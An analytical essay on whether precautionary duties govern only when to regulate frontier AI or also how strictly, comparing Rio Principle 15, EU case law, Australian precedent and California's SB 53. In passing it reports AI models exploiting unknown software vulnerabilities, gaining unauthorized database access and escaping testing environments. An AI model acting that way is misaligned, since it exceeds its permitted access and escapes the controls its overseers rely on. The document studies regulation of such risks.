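# Precautionary duties and frontier AI: do they decide only when to regulate, or also how strictly?

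## When to act and how strictly: the two questions

A precautionary duty is a duty to act against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat exists or how large it is. It may be an established legal duty or a principle that its supporters argue is one. The idea began in environmental and health regulation, where regulators had often disregarded early warnings because nobody could yet prove what caused the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where scientists often established the link with lung disease too late to prevent severe damage. Precaution became a standard part of environmental treaties in the late 1980s. John Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* (2002) cites a survey of international law that found references to it in fifty-three binding instruments. Some lawyers now argue that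 it extends to artificial intelligence.

Scholars disagree about whether a precautionary duty only lets a government regulate earlier, without waiting for proof, or also affects how strict the resulting rule is. Rules can range from a duty to notify the authorities to a ban.

### A training run whose dangers experts dispute

Suppose a company in California plans to train an AI model larger than any it has built before. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters using a large body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The company expects to use more than 10^26 FLOPs. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do 10^26.

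The figure matters because California has made it a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run, and the act applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model if it intends to use that much computation. A compute cap, by contrast, is an amount of computation that developers may not exceed at all, or not without permission.

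Nobody can say with confidence what the finished model might do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who give such warnings claim only that the risk is unclear and so can't be discounted, not that its probability is high. Some lesser harms are no longer in doubt. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and have gained unauthorized access to external databases. These harms fall far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

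This is a case of scientific uncertainty, meaning that the evidence cannot settle whether a harm exists, how likely it is or how extensive it would be. Decision theorists distinguish more finely between risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, uncertainty, where the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or imprecise, and ignorance, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. The training run lies somewhere between uncertainty and ignorance.

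Deciding whether the state may or must act before experts agree does not settle how strict the rule should be. Two legislators might both think the present evidence is enough to regulate the training run, but one wants the company to publish its safety tests, while the other wants no training above the threshold until somebody has shown that it is safe. Two others might agree that a proven danger of catastrophe would justify a ban, but disagree about whether today's evidence justifies even requiring the company to file a form.

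Governments already differ widely on how strict to be. The US federal government has largely favored voluntary safeguards, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*, an overview of the emerging rules. SB 53 makes some duties compulsory, but they mainly concern openness, and the act gives no official the power to stop a training run. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

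In November 2026 the office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced recommendations that go much further but are not yet law. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would shrink to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor's office defended the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Politicians draw on the same evidence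 to argue that the state should act and that it should act more strictly, which may be one reason why people treat the two questions as one.

### The wording of Rio Principle 15

Applegate considers Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) the most authoritative statement of precaution. Its first sentence commits states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". The second applies only where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In those cases, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

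Other treaties word the principle differently, and critics have complained that a principle with so many versions has no fixed meaning. Applegate replies that American property law has the same problem. Courts in the fifty states each have their own formula for adverse possession, the rule by which a long-term occupier can become the owner of land, but teachers still identify a common set of elements. He identifies four for precaution: trigger, timing, response and iteration.

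The trigger is the danger that justifies a regulatory response. It combines the seriousness of the expected harm with the amount and quality of the evidence for it, and drafters can set a high or low bar for either. Timing is when regulators decide to act relative to when the danger is first understood. Applegate regards timing as the core of the precautionary principle because it puts action before certainty. A rule that construction workers wear hard hats needs no such principle, since everyone understands the danger. The principle is needed for a rule on chemicals that may disrupt hormones, because scientists have yet to establish the causes of that danger.

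The response is whatever the regulator then does. Applegate finds that none of the texts is as absolute as a ban, though critics often equate the response with one. The possible responses he lists include field tests, process controls, time-limited approval, testing before release and further research. Finally, iteration means revisiting the decision. A regulator who acts under uncertainty acts tentatively, because the rule may prove too strict or too lenient as knowledge improves. Somebody therefore has to work on reducing the uncertainty.

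The table shows which words of Principle 15 express each element. The last column extends Applegate's 2002 scheme to SB 53, a kind of law he had no examples of at the time.

| Element | Words in Rio Principle 15 | Counterpart in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Timing | "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" | The act covers developers from the start of training, without proof that the model is harmful |
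| Response | "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" | Published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports |
| Iteration | Implied in "full scientific certainty" | Yearly review of the act's definitions, the first due by January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 uses a number of computing operations as its threshold, as a proxy for a danger that legislators cannot measure directly. Iteration in Principle 15 has to be inferred. Applegate reasons that science can approach full certainty by degrees but never reach it, which implies that regulators will return to the question. A world trade agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health explicitly requires a state that adopts a provisional measure on insufficient evidence to look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. SB 53 also relies heavily on iteration. Ziosi and colleagues describe an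 "evidence dilemma", in which premature rules may entrench ineffective policies while delay may leave society exposed, and they present the act as a way to produce evidence for later, perhaps stricter, rules.

The term "cost-effective" limits the response. It qualifies the measures and does not affect which threats count as serious or how much proof a regulator needs. Applegate treats the phrase about states' capabilities as a further limit on the response. But cost can also affect the decision whether to act at all. If no cost-effective measure exists, the sentence does not forbid postponement, and a state may wait for better evidence.

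Applegate argues that drafters weakened the precautionary principle element by element over the years. He also cites a warning by the philosopher Per Sandin against judging any element alone, because weakness or vagueness in one makes the whole formulation weak or vague. For example, a treaty that lets regulators act on the faintest suspicion could achieve very little if it only lets them commission a study.

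### Permission and obligation

The wording of Principle 15 separates whether a state may act from whether it must. The principle rules out lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, but this falls short of requiring action. If it applied to AI, a government that did not intervene in a training run could not defend itself by saying that the danger was unproven. It could still say that the available measures were not cost-effective or that they exceeded its capabilities.

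Applegate borrows three models of how uncertainty relates to action from the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. In the mildest, the Rio model, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the middle one, uncertainty justifies regulation; Applegate's example is the European Community treaty, under which preventive action "should be taken". In the strongest, uncertainty requires restrictions, and whoever creates the risk bears the burden of proving safety. Licensing schemes for pesticides and medicines work like this, but Applegate knows of no version of the precautionary principle that expressly requires it. Principle 15 contains nothing on the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement, which around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, places that burden on the proponent of an activity. Sandin grades the force of the command more finely, according to whether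 action is allowable, justified, recommended or mandatory.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate against the possibility of human extinction by AI, even though science has reached no consensus on its probability. They base this duty on two premises, that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the right to life places positive obligations on states. The first premise is more open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal scope remains debated, and Applegate records that commentators disagree about whether it belongs to customary international law. He also quotes the American official John Graham, who compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn.

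If the argument succeeds, the state must do something about the training run, but the argument does not yet determine how much. The state might meet its duty by requiring notice of large runs, while a state that is merely permitted to act might choose a ban. Due diligence is a familiar form of such open-ended duties in international law. It requires a state to make appropriate efforts to prevent harm, and a tribunal judges the state's conduct, not the result. Wiener's strongest model is the exception. It imposes a duty to restrict an activity until its proponent proves it safe, so the state must both act and act severely. This makes it easy to mistake any talk of obligation for talk of strictness.

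### Standards that decide how strict a rule is

Once a state has decided to regulate the run, it can let cost into the rule in several ways.

Cost-effectiveness means reaching a given level of protection at the lowest cost. It does not measure whether that level is worth its cost.

Cost-benefit analysis sets the level itself, by comparing the value of the harm avoided with the cost of avoiding it. A safety measure that costs more than the expected harm it prevents fails this test, even when the company carries it out as cheaply as possible.

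Proportionality is a legal test that requires a measure to suit its aim, go no further than needed and not burden people excessively. A court applying it reviews a measure someone else has chosen, and more than one level of strictness may pass.

A feasibility standard requires as much protection as the regulated companies can achieve with the technology and money available to them. Cost limits how much the standard can require, but nobody has to put a value on the harm.

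On these definitions, the term "cost-effective" in Principle 15 adds little, since it presupposes a level of protection that must be set some other way. Applegate gives the term more weight, reading it as part of a general turn, by 1992, toward accepting some optimal level of risk, which regulators usually find by looking at costs and benefits. By his account, the European Commission was more explicit in its 2000 statement on precaution, where it insisted on proportionate responses and a preliminary cost-benefit analysis.

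A margin of safety has the opposite effect, because it adds protection beyond what the known evidence of harm would call for. If tests suggested that models became dangerous at a certain level of capability, a regulator using such a margin would impose controls below that level, in case the tests were wrong.

### The two readings

On the trigger-only reading, a precautionary duty determines only when to regulate a suspected danger. The state must not, or need not, wait for proof that the training run is dangerous. Whether the company must then file a notice, submit to outside testing or abandon the run depends on the relevant statute, one of the cost standards or political judgment. Someone who holds this view can read "cost-effective" as a sign that the drafters at Rio left strictness to a separate economic test.

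The other reading is that the duty determines both when to regulate and how strictly, because the reasons for acting early are also reasons for acting firmly. If the harm would be irreversible and its probability is unknown, the duty calls for more protection than the known evidence supports, perhaps through a margin of safety or by making the developer prove that the run is safe. Supporters can appeal to the same words of Principle 15, which cover the response as well as the trigger. Some philosophers make this explicit in their versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one by David Resnik that calls for "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats, and Resnik's criteria for a reasonable measure include proportionality to the threat and cost-effectiveness.

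People on both sides can agree that California was entitled to regulate large training runs before anyone knew how dangerous they were. For example, they might disagree about whether this uncertainty means that a rule only requiring companies to report on their runs would fall short of the precautionary duty.

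## How legal tests separate the trigger from the response

Lawyers usually apply a precautionary duty in two stages. They first ask whether the threat is grave enough, and the evidence for it good enough, to call for precaution. If so, they choose a measure. *A Precautionary Tale* describes this pattern using Per Sandin's scheme, in which a duty to act arises once the threat and the uncertainty both reach a defined level. The pattern does not fix how strict the action must be, so it seems to support the view that precautionary duties decide only when to regulate. The tests themselves separate the two stages less clearly, because regulators consider the gravity of the harm and the evidence again when they choose the measure.

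### How grave the harm must be

In *Third Leg of the Tripod*, the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argues that whether customary international law permits or requires precaution depends on the harm a state fears. Customary law develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. In his view, a state has a right to take precautionary action when it has reasonable grounds for concern that significant environmental harm may follow, and also a duty to act if the feared harm is serious or irreversible. The precautionary principle does not apply to trivial harm.

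Significant harm is tangible, appreciable and measurable, but this describes the damage a regulator fears, so the regulator doesn't have to measure any actual damage before acting. Serious harm is a greater degree of harm, and Trouwborst judges it mainly by how far the damage would spread and how long it would last. If hunting, disease and habitat loss decimated lions across Africa, the harm would plainly be serious, but if they reduced the lions in a single national park by a quarter, the answer would depend much more on a value judgment. The fewer animals a species has left, the smaller the loss that counts as serious.

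Irreversibility doesn't fit on this scale, since a permanent loss can be small. Trouwborst also counts damage as irreversible if it is so for practical purposes, such as when nature would need several human generations to repair it. States have some discretion in applying these labels, but their earlier statements can limit it. A government that has signed a treaty calling the loss of wetlands irreparable will struggle to argue that draining a wetland does no lasting harm.

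Trouwborst explains that a state's right to protect its own environment matters most when it conflicts with other states' rights, for example in shipping or trade. The duty to act is more recent, and he bases it partly on Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. He argues that a ban on postponing measures implies that the state ought to adopt them, and so amounts to an obligation to act. He adds that nearly every legal text he reviewed uses words like "shall", "must" or "should". The only permissive provision he found is in the world trade agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. This is good evidence of what those texts require of states that have accepted them, but weaker evidence of a custom that binds every state, which other commentators still dispute.

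### How much evidence the trigger requires

Trouwborst takes "reasonable grounds for concern" to mean more than a theoretical possibility, but not any particular probability. He also thinks the grounds need not be scientific. He imagines a river where large numbers of dead fish surface a few days after a new factory upstream starts discharging waste. Nobody has studied what the substances in the waste do to fish, and experts need several weeks to find out. In his view, the authorities may shut the factory in the meantime because the circumstances give them good reason to suspect it.

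European Union institutions ask for a scientific basis for precaution. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a Communication explaining when and how it would use the precautionary principle. Under the Communication, officials may invoke the principle if they have identified potentially dangerous effects of a phenomenon, product or process and scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. They should start with as complete an evaluation as possible and note the degree of uncertainty at each stage.

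Two years later the EU's Court of First Instance set a similar threshold in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). Farmers had been adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to speed up growth. Some scientists feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the drug's authorization as a feed additive, even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had not found an immediate risk to public health. Pfizer challenged the ban, and the court upheld it.

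The court held that the institutions could not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a scientifically unverified conjecture. Without this limit, almost anything could meet the trigger, because no manufacturer can prove that a product carries no risk. The scientific data available at the time had to adequately support the concern that resistance would spread to people, but the Council did not have to prove that it would. The Council could also depart from its committee's advice, provided that it relied on evidence of comparable scientific weight. In *Alpharma*, decided the same day, the court added, in a passage that Trouwborst quotes, that precaution may oblige an authority to act before any harmful effect has appeared.

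Trouwborst's example of dead fish might also satisfy the court, since a sudden die-off just downstream of a new factory is an observation that scientists can use. The two tests differ more over threats that give no visible warning. For those, the EU institutions would need a worked-out scientific case, while Trouwborst would leave more to the government's judgment, as long as it had more than a mere hypothesis.

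### Choosing a measure

Trouwborst requires precautionary action to be both effective and proportional. A measure is effective if it is likely to prevent the harm, and he considers the precautionary principle meaningless without this requirement. Effectiveness limits how lenient a rule can be, because a measure too weak to prevent the harm would not satisfy the duty. Proportionality limits how strict it can be, because the strictness of a measure should match the gravity and likelihood of the harm and the strength of the evidence for it. If a government can't tell which measure would work, Trouwborst wants it to err on the side of protection.

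Trouwborst illustrates the whole test with the danger of a large asteroid striking the Earth. An impact could wipe out millions of species, and the chance, though tiny, is more than hypothetical. He concludes that states have a duty to take effective and proportional measures, and he counts among them two studies of the problem that the US Congress authorized NASA to carry out in 1990.

The example also exposes a weakness in Trouwborst's account. A study can't deflect an asteroid, so it is effective only as a first step, and it is a mild response to a danger that could end human life. Yet his own diagram of gravity against likelihood places very grave but unlikely harms in an area labeled "rigorous measures". A government could learn from the diagram to do more about a worse threat, but not how much to do about any particular one.

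The 1982 World Charter for Nature grades activities by their danger to nature and attaches a response to each grade. People must avoid activities that are likely to cause irreversible damage. If an activity is likely to pose a significant risk, its proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and the activity should not proceed if nobody fully understands its possible effects. Activities that may only disturb nature require a prior assessment and planning to minimize the damage. Under the charter, deciding how dangerous an activity is therefore largely determines how strictly to treat it.

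The Commission's Communication leaves this more open. A precautionary measure must be proportional to the chosen level of protection and must not discriminate between comparable situations. It should also be consistent with similar measures already in force. Officials must examine the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. They must review the measure as new scientific data appear, and they should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

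The phrase "chosen level of protection" matters most for strictness. The Commission describes deciding how much risk a society should accept as a political responsibility, and officials then fit the measure to that level. A parliament that wants almost complete safety and one that tolerates some danger could therefore adopt very different rules for the same product, and both could be proportional. The Commission accepts that a total ban will be excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others.

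The Commission asks for an economic cost-benefit analysis where one is appropriate and feasible, but it also lets officials consider how well a measure would work and whether the public would accept it. It repeats the EU courts' position that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations.

In *Pfizer*, the court considered cost as part of the proportionality test, and described cost-benefit analysis as one expression of that test. It asked whether the ban went further than necessary and whether its disadvantages were out of proportion to its aims. It gave the Council wide discretion and would have intervened only if the ban had been manifestly inappropriate. Farmers could raise animals without the antibiotic, even if it cost them more, and the court put public health ahead of such losses. This review was much looser than an economist's cost-benefit analysis.

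A regulator can still fail at this stage by not examining costs at all. In 2013 the Commission restricted the insecticide fipronil to protect honeybees. In *BASF Agro v Commission* (T-584/13, 2018), the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) annulled most of these restrictions because the Commission had not first assessed their impact. The judges held the Commission to its own Communication and treated the assessment as part of proportionality. They did not find that fipronil was safe or that the restrictions were too severe, and on the same day they upheld restrictions on three other insecticides that the Commission had adopted for the same purpose. The fault was in how the Commission had reached its decision, and it might have adopted equally strict restrictions after an assessment.

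### The phone mast in Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council

A 2006 Australian case gives the most complete version of the two-stage test. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the telecommunications company Telstra wanted to build a mobile phone base station in Cheltenham, New South Wales, where coverage was poor. Some residents feared that its radiofrequency energy would harm their health, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the state's Land and Environment Court, where Justice Brian Preston heard the case. His later paper, *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017), defends the test and explains it step by step.

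Precaution applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. To judge how serious the threat is, a court looks at its geographic scale, how long the effects would last, the value of what is at risk, and how easily anyone could manage or reverse the damage. The court also considers public concern, but it has to ask whether the concern is rational and what evidence supports it.

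The statutes borrow the phrase "full scientific certainty" from Principle 15. Science never reaches full certainty, so a literal reading would cover every case. Preston therefore requires considerable uncertainty. If scientists understand a danger well enough to establish its cause and calculate its probability, the authorities should still act, but he calls this prevention rather than precaution.

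Pure speculation doesn't count as scientific uncertainty. Preston adopts a test of "reasonable scientific plausibility" from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. A purely theoretical risk can pass if someone has formulated the hypothesis rigorously and part of the scientific community, even a minority, supports it. The danger from a very large AI training run might qualify. The survey that Druzin and colleagues cite suggests that enough AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the test also requires a rigorous hypothesis, which a survey of opinions can't provide.

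Once both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. A developer who fails to show this can still succeed, because the decision-maker weighs the assumed damage together with social and economic factors and need not give it overriding weight.

The measure must then be proportionate to the threat. Preston asks for a reasonable balance between the seriousness of the threat and the burden of strict measures, including lost livelihoods and opportunities. He rejects a standard of zero risk. His example is Queensland's policy on firefighting foam. Foams that contain fluorine persist in the environment, so the policy recommends replacing the most worrying of them and allows certain others only when no viable alternative exists. It recommends reasonable and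 practical steps to contain and dispose of fluorine-free foams, which break down.

The court never reached this stage with Telstra's mast. The mast's emissions were well below the limit in the relevant health standard, and the court had no evidence that it would harm anyone's health or make the area less pleasant to live in. The court considered the residents' fears to have no rational foundation. Without a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the precautionary principle did not apply, so the court gave Telstra permission to build, subject to conditions. Preston's account of the burden of proof and of proportionate measures therefore did not decide the case. Later courts have cited the test repeatedly, but on strictness *Telstra* is guidance from an experienced judge rather than an example of a court choosing a precautionary measure.

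### Whether the two stages are independent

Preston accepts that his two conditions are connected. The graver the feared damage, the less certain anybody has to be that it will happen before regulating is justified. Graver damage also calls for stricter regulation. Trouwborst's position is similar. He presents action as the third element of precaution, alongside harm and uncertainty, but he calls it a function of the other two and gives it no axis of its own in his diagram.

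Let G be the gravity of the feared harm and E the strength of the evidence. A regulator may act when E is at least t(G), a threshold that falls as G rises. The strictness of the measure is f(G, E), which rises with G. Whether to act and how strictly both depend on G and E, just as a doctor may use a blood pressure reading both to decide whether to treat a patient and to choose the dose. But t and f are separate functions, so people who agree about one can disagree about the other.

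Trouwborst and Preston agree that responses should be stricter for graver threats. If two threats had equally good evidence behind them and would cost the same to control, a regulator who responded more weakly to the graver one would go against both accounts. To that extent, precaution influences strictness. But neither author says how strict the response should be for the least grave threats, or how sharply strictness should increase with gravity. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that, in the view of most experts, precaution doesn't dictate any particular measure, such as a ban. The OECD finds that governments apply the principle with a high degree of discretion, often in heavily politicized decisions, and that systematic patterns are hard to detect even within a single country.

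Trouwborst and Preston disagree about how evidence should affect strictness. Trouwborst wants stricter measures as the evidence of harm grows. Preston wrote in *Telstra* that more significant and more uncertain threats require more precaution. On a literal reading, if new research strengthened the suspicion that a chemical causes cancer, Trouwborst would tighten the rule, while Preston might relax it because the threat had become less uncertain.

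The conflict shrinks if we separate how likely a harm is from how well we know that likelihood. Suppose scientists can say only that the probability of a disaster is between 1 and 40 percent. That may justify more protection than a reliably measured probability of 5 percent, because the true figure could be much higher. Preston's passage mentions both probability and uncertainty, so he may have had something like this in mind, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other.

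The shift in the burden of proof connects the stages more directly. Once the principle is triggered, the decision-maker treats a possible harm as certain, and measures designed for certain harm tend to be stricter. The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel, whose criticisms Preston sets out, finds this too stark. She thinks the decision-maker should compare the risk-weighted consequences of the available options without assuming that the damage will occur. Preston replies that a decision-maker who didn't assume damage would have little reason to weigh those consequences seriously. He adds that the principle must carry weight in the decision once it applies, or it would be only an aspiration. This is a significant concession to the stringency reading because Preston is the judge who wrote the two-stage test.

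Schuijers (2023), in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change*, argues that a developer can hardly prove a risk is negligible when uncertainty about that same risk is what made the principle apply. She prefers to describe the principle as lowering the standard of proof for whoever alleges the harm. Once that standard is met, the decision-maker must take a precautionary approach, and other objectives cannot cancel that requirement. She agrees that the principle prescribes no particular measure, but the facts may leave only a narrow range of suitable ones.

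Schuijers also argues that courts can check whether someone has applied the principle. In 2020 an Australian federal judge ruled that the logging company VicForests could not carry out its plans in the habitat of an endangered possum, partly because of its duty to apply the precautionary principle. The appeal court overturned the decision in 2021 but upheld the findings on precaution.

Peel's other main objection is to using thresholds at all. She argues that the threat and the uncertainty about it are too closely connected to assess separately, and that separating them pushes aside whatever scientists can't quantify. Vlek, in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*, cites a related point by Giandomenico Majone, a critic of the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is a matter of degree. Yet under Preston's test, a small difference in evidence can decide whether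 an authority ignores a threat or assumes it is real.

Preston bases his answer mainly on the wording of the statutes. The principle applies "if there are threats" of serious or irreversible damage, and he thinks legislators would have had to draft it differently to avoid setting conditions. He also asks what precaution anyone could take against a scientifically implausible threat, other than prohibiting every development about which somebody raises an alarm. His argument gives a good reason to require some minimum of evidence, but it doesn't show that the strictness of the response should jump as soon as the evidence reaches that minimum.

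The response can also affect whether the trigger is met. Preston's factors for judging the seriousness of a threat include how manageable the damage is and how difficult and expensive it would be to reverse. In a 2012 case, a court in the Australian state of Victoria found that logging posed no real threat of serious damage to threatened animals because of the protective measures already in place. Telstra's mast likewise did not meet the trigger because it complied with an existing health standard.

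Two judges of Australia's Full Federal Court may have linked the trigger more closely to the response. They suggested a further condition for applying the precautionary principle, that somebody must be "postponing" a measure. If other courts accept this condition, they will have to identify a possible measure before deciding whether the principle applies. The law firm Maddocks describes the judges' reading as restrictive and a departure from the principle's common use.

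Like the logging company, an AI developer could argue that its safeguards already make the danger from a training run less than serious, so no precautionary duty arises. The regulator would then have to decide how good the safeguards must be before it could determine whether the duty applied.

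## The case that precaution sets only the trigger

The trigger-only reading starts from the negative wording of Rio Principle 15, which rules out only lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. On this reading, a government may still postpone a measure because it costs too much or because another danger is more urgent.

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes prescriptive precautionary principles, which require some action against an uncertain threat, from argumentative ones, which only restrict the arguments people may use. It places Principle 15 in the second group. Such a restriction can't settle how strict a regulation should be, because a legislator can drop the forbidden argument and defend a lenient rule on other grounds.

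Applegate also notes that the principle sets no rule on the burden of proof and treats uncertainty only as a "reason" for "postponing" measures. He thinks this might suggest that the principle concerns only timing and otherwise operates within whatever rules of proof a country already has. For example, a drug company would still have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and a regulator would still have to make the case against most industrial chemicals.

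The legal scholar Christopher Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, attributes the vagueness of such texts to how diplomats negotiate them. Negotiators of a broad agreement may agree on little more than the words, and vague words help them reach a consensus. Governments that wanted very different rules could all sign Principle 15 because it left strictness open. But in disputes over climate change or genetically modified organisms, Stone writes, practically nobody wants to wait for full certainty. People disagree about how much to do, if anything, given what they know about the science and the costs, and he finds Principle 15 no help with that.

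### How much caution

The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky made a similar complaint in *Law: Scientific Uncertainty and the Precautionary Principle* (1991) and returned to it in a 2004 book chapter. He called the principle "too vague to serve as a regulatory standard" because it does not specify how much caution to take. A regulator limiting a chemical in drinking water needs a number, and advice to be cautious fits any number below the level known to cause harm.

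Sandin and colleagues accept that the precautionary principle's vagueness is a problem but think lawmakers can fix it by specifying the hazards, the level of evidence, the types of measure and whether those measures are mandatory. They point out that a rival rule, such as reducing risks only when science justifies it, is just as unspecific. Some rivals do have the advantage of a clearer meaning, developed through years of official guidance and court decisions. This defense is compatible with the trigger-only reading, because if lawmakers have to add the types of measure themselves, two legislatures could add different ones without either misunderstanding the principle.

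In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002), the legal scholar Richard Stewart separates four versions of the precautionary principle. The weakest, which he calls "non-preclusion", holds that scientific uncertainty should not automatically preclude regulating an activity that may cause significant harm. A regulator who examines uncertain evidence and decides not to regulate can still comply with it. The three stronger versions also prescribe a kind of response, up to prohibition.

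Stewart rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he thinks would reduce social welfare, and holds that uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution. He would still let regulators consider society's aversion to the risk of large harm and the value of learning more before an activity goes ahead. Either could lead to a strict rule. Suppose six months of testing would probably reveal whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, and waiting would place little burden on its developer. A regulator could order the delay because the information is worth more than the lost time. If the same delay would place a heavy burden on the developer and the tests would reveal almost nothing, the regulator would have no reason to order it, even though the uncertainty would be just as great.

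Stone uses a house to illustrate how people already decide how much caution to take against ordinary risks. A woman plans to build a $200,000 house on a hillside where fires sometimes break out, and her expected loss, based on fire records, is $200 a year. Because she is averse to risk, she might pay $250 a year to be rid of it, $50 more than her expected loss. A less risk-averse neighbor might pay only $210. Both are being cautious, and no general principle could determine which of them has the right amount of caution. Societies can likewise pay extra for safety by setting stricter pollution limits. Stone warns that new technologies lack comparable records, so if precaution sets only the trigger, decisions about strictness may fall to economists who don't have the data to make them.

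### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The trigger-only reading also avoids a well-known objection to strong forms of precaution, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) sets out in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. On his account, a risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility to create a presumption in favor of stringent controls. Sunstein argues that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

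One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the permitted level from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, so the strong principle forbids keeping it. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Expensive regulation may cause deaths by making people poorer, and the estimates Sunstein cites range from one death for every $7 million spent to one for every $50 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between 4 and 29 deaths annually. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher bills would push households toward private wells, which are highly contaminated. The strong principle therefore forbids the new limit too.

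Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and he acknowledges that researchers dispute the link between regulatory spending and deaths. His argument still works because the strong principle requires only a plausible risk. The same problem arises with nuclear power, where a ban may lead a country to burn more coal, and with new medicines, where long testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones.

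Principle 15 does not produce this conflict. A command to stop anything that might kill people would forbid both the arsenic and the costly rule against it, so nobody could fully obey it. Principle 15 only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse, and a government can follow that rule for both dangers. It can accept that doubts about arsenic are no reason to delay a stricter limit, and that doubts about the effects of higher water bills are no reason to ignore them, and then choose a limit by comparing the dangers. Sunstein uses Principle 15 as an example of a weak version of the precautionary principle, and calls weak versions "unobjectionable and important".

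His objection is weaker against more moderate forms of the stringency reading. Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative text that requires action without any particular evidence of a hazard. They suggest that regulators set a minimum level of evidence, or ignore risks below some very small probability. They imagine a food coloring that gives each consumer a one in 10^19 chance of cancer over a lifetime. Even if everyone on Earth ate it, the chance that anyone would get cancer from it would be under one in a billion, and a regulator with a probability cutoff of this kind would not regulate it.

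A cutoff wouldn't resolve the arsenic case, because somebody has to weigh substantial risks on both sides. But a supporter of the stringency reading could accept this weighing and ask only that grave and irreversible harms count for more. Sunstein's objection rules out the much more ambitious claim that there should be a presumption of strict control against every plausible risk.

### How treaty texts weakened the principle

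Applegate's account of how drafters weakened the principle offers a different kind of support, and two pairs of texts illustrate the change.

The first pair concerns the trigger. In the North Sea Declaration of 1987, mostly northern European governments applied precaution to substances with "possibly damaging effects". Five years later, Principle 15 covered only "serious or irreversible damage". An official who suspected that a discharge slightly slowed shellfish growth could have relied on the earlier text but probably not on the later one.

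The second pair concerns the response. African states signed the Bamako Convention in 1991 because they considered an existing global treaty too weak, since it let companies export hazardous waste to poor countries if the receiving government consented. The Bamako Convention requires the strictest possible response to imports. Its parties must ban all imports of hazardous waste into Africa from outside states, "for any reason", and treat them as a crime. Two years later, the world trade agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health set an upper limit on strictness by allowing protective measures "only to the extent necessary" to protect life or health.

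These comparisons don't prove that time caused the change. The North Sea Declaration was not binding, and its signatories had similar interests. The Bamako Convention was meant to end a trade, whereas the 1993 agreement was meant to promote one. Applegate accepts that region and subject matter affect the wording, and that no single factor explains every text.

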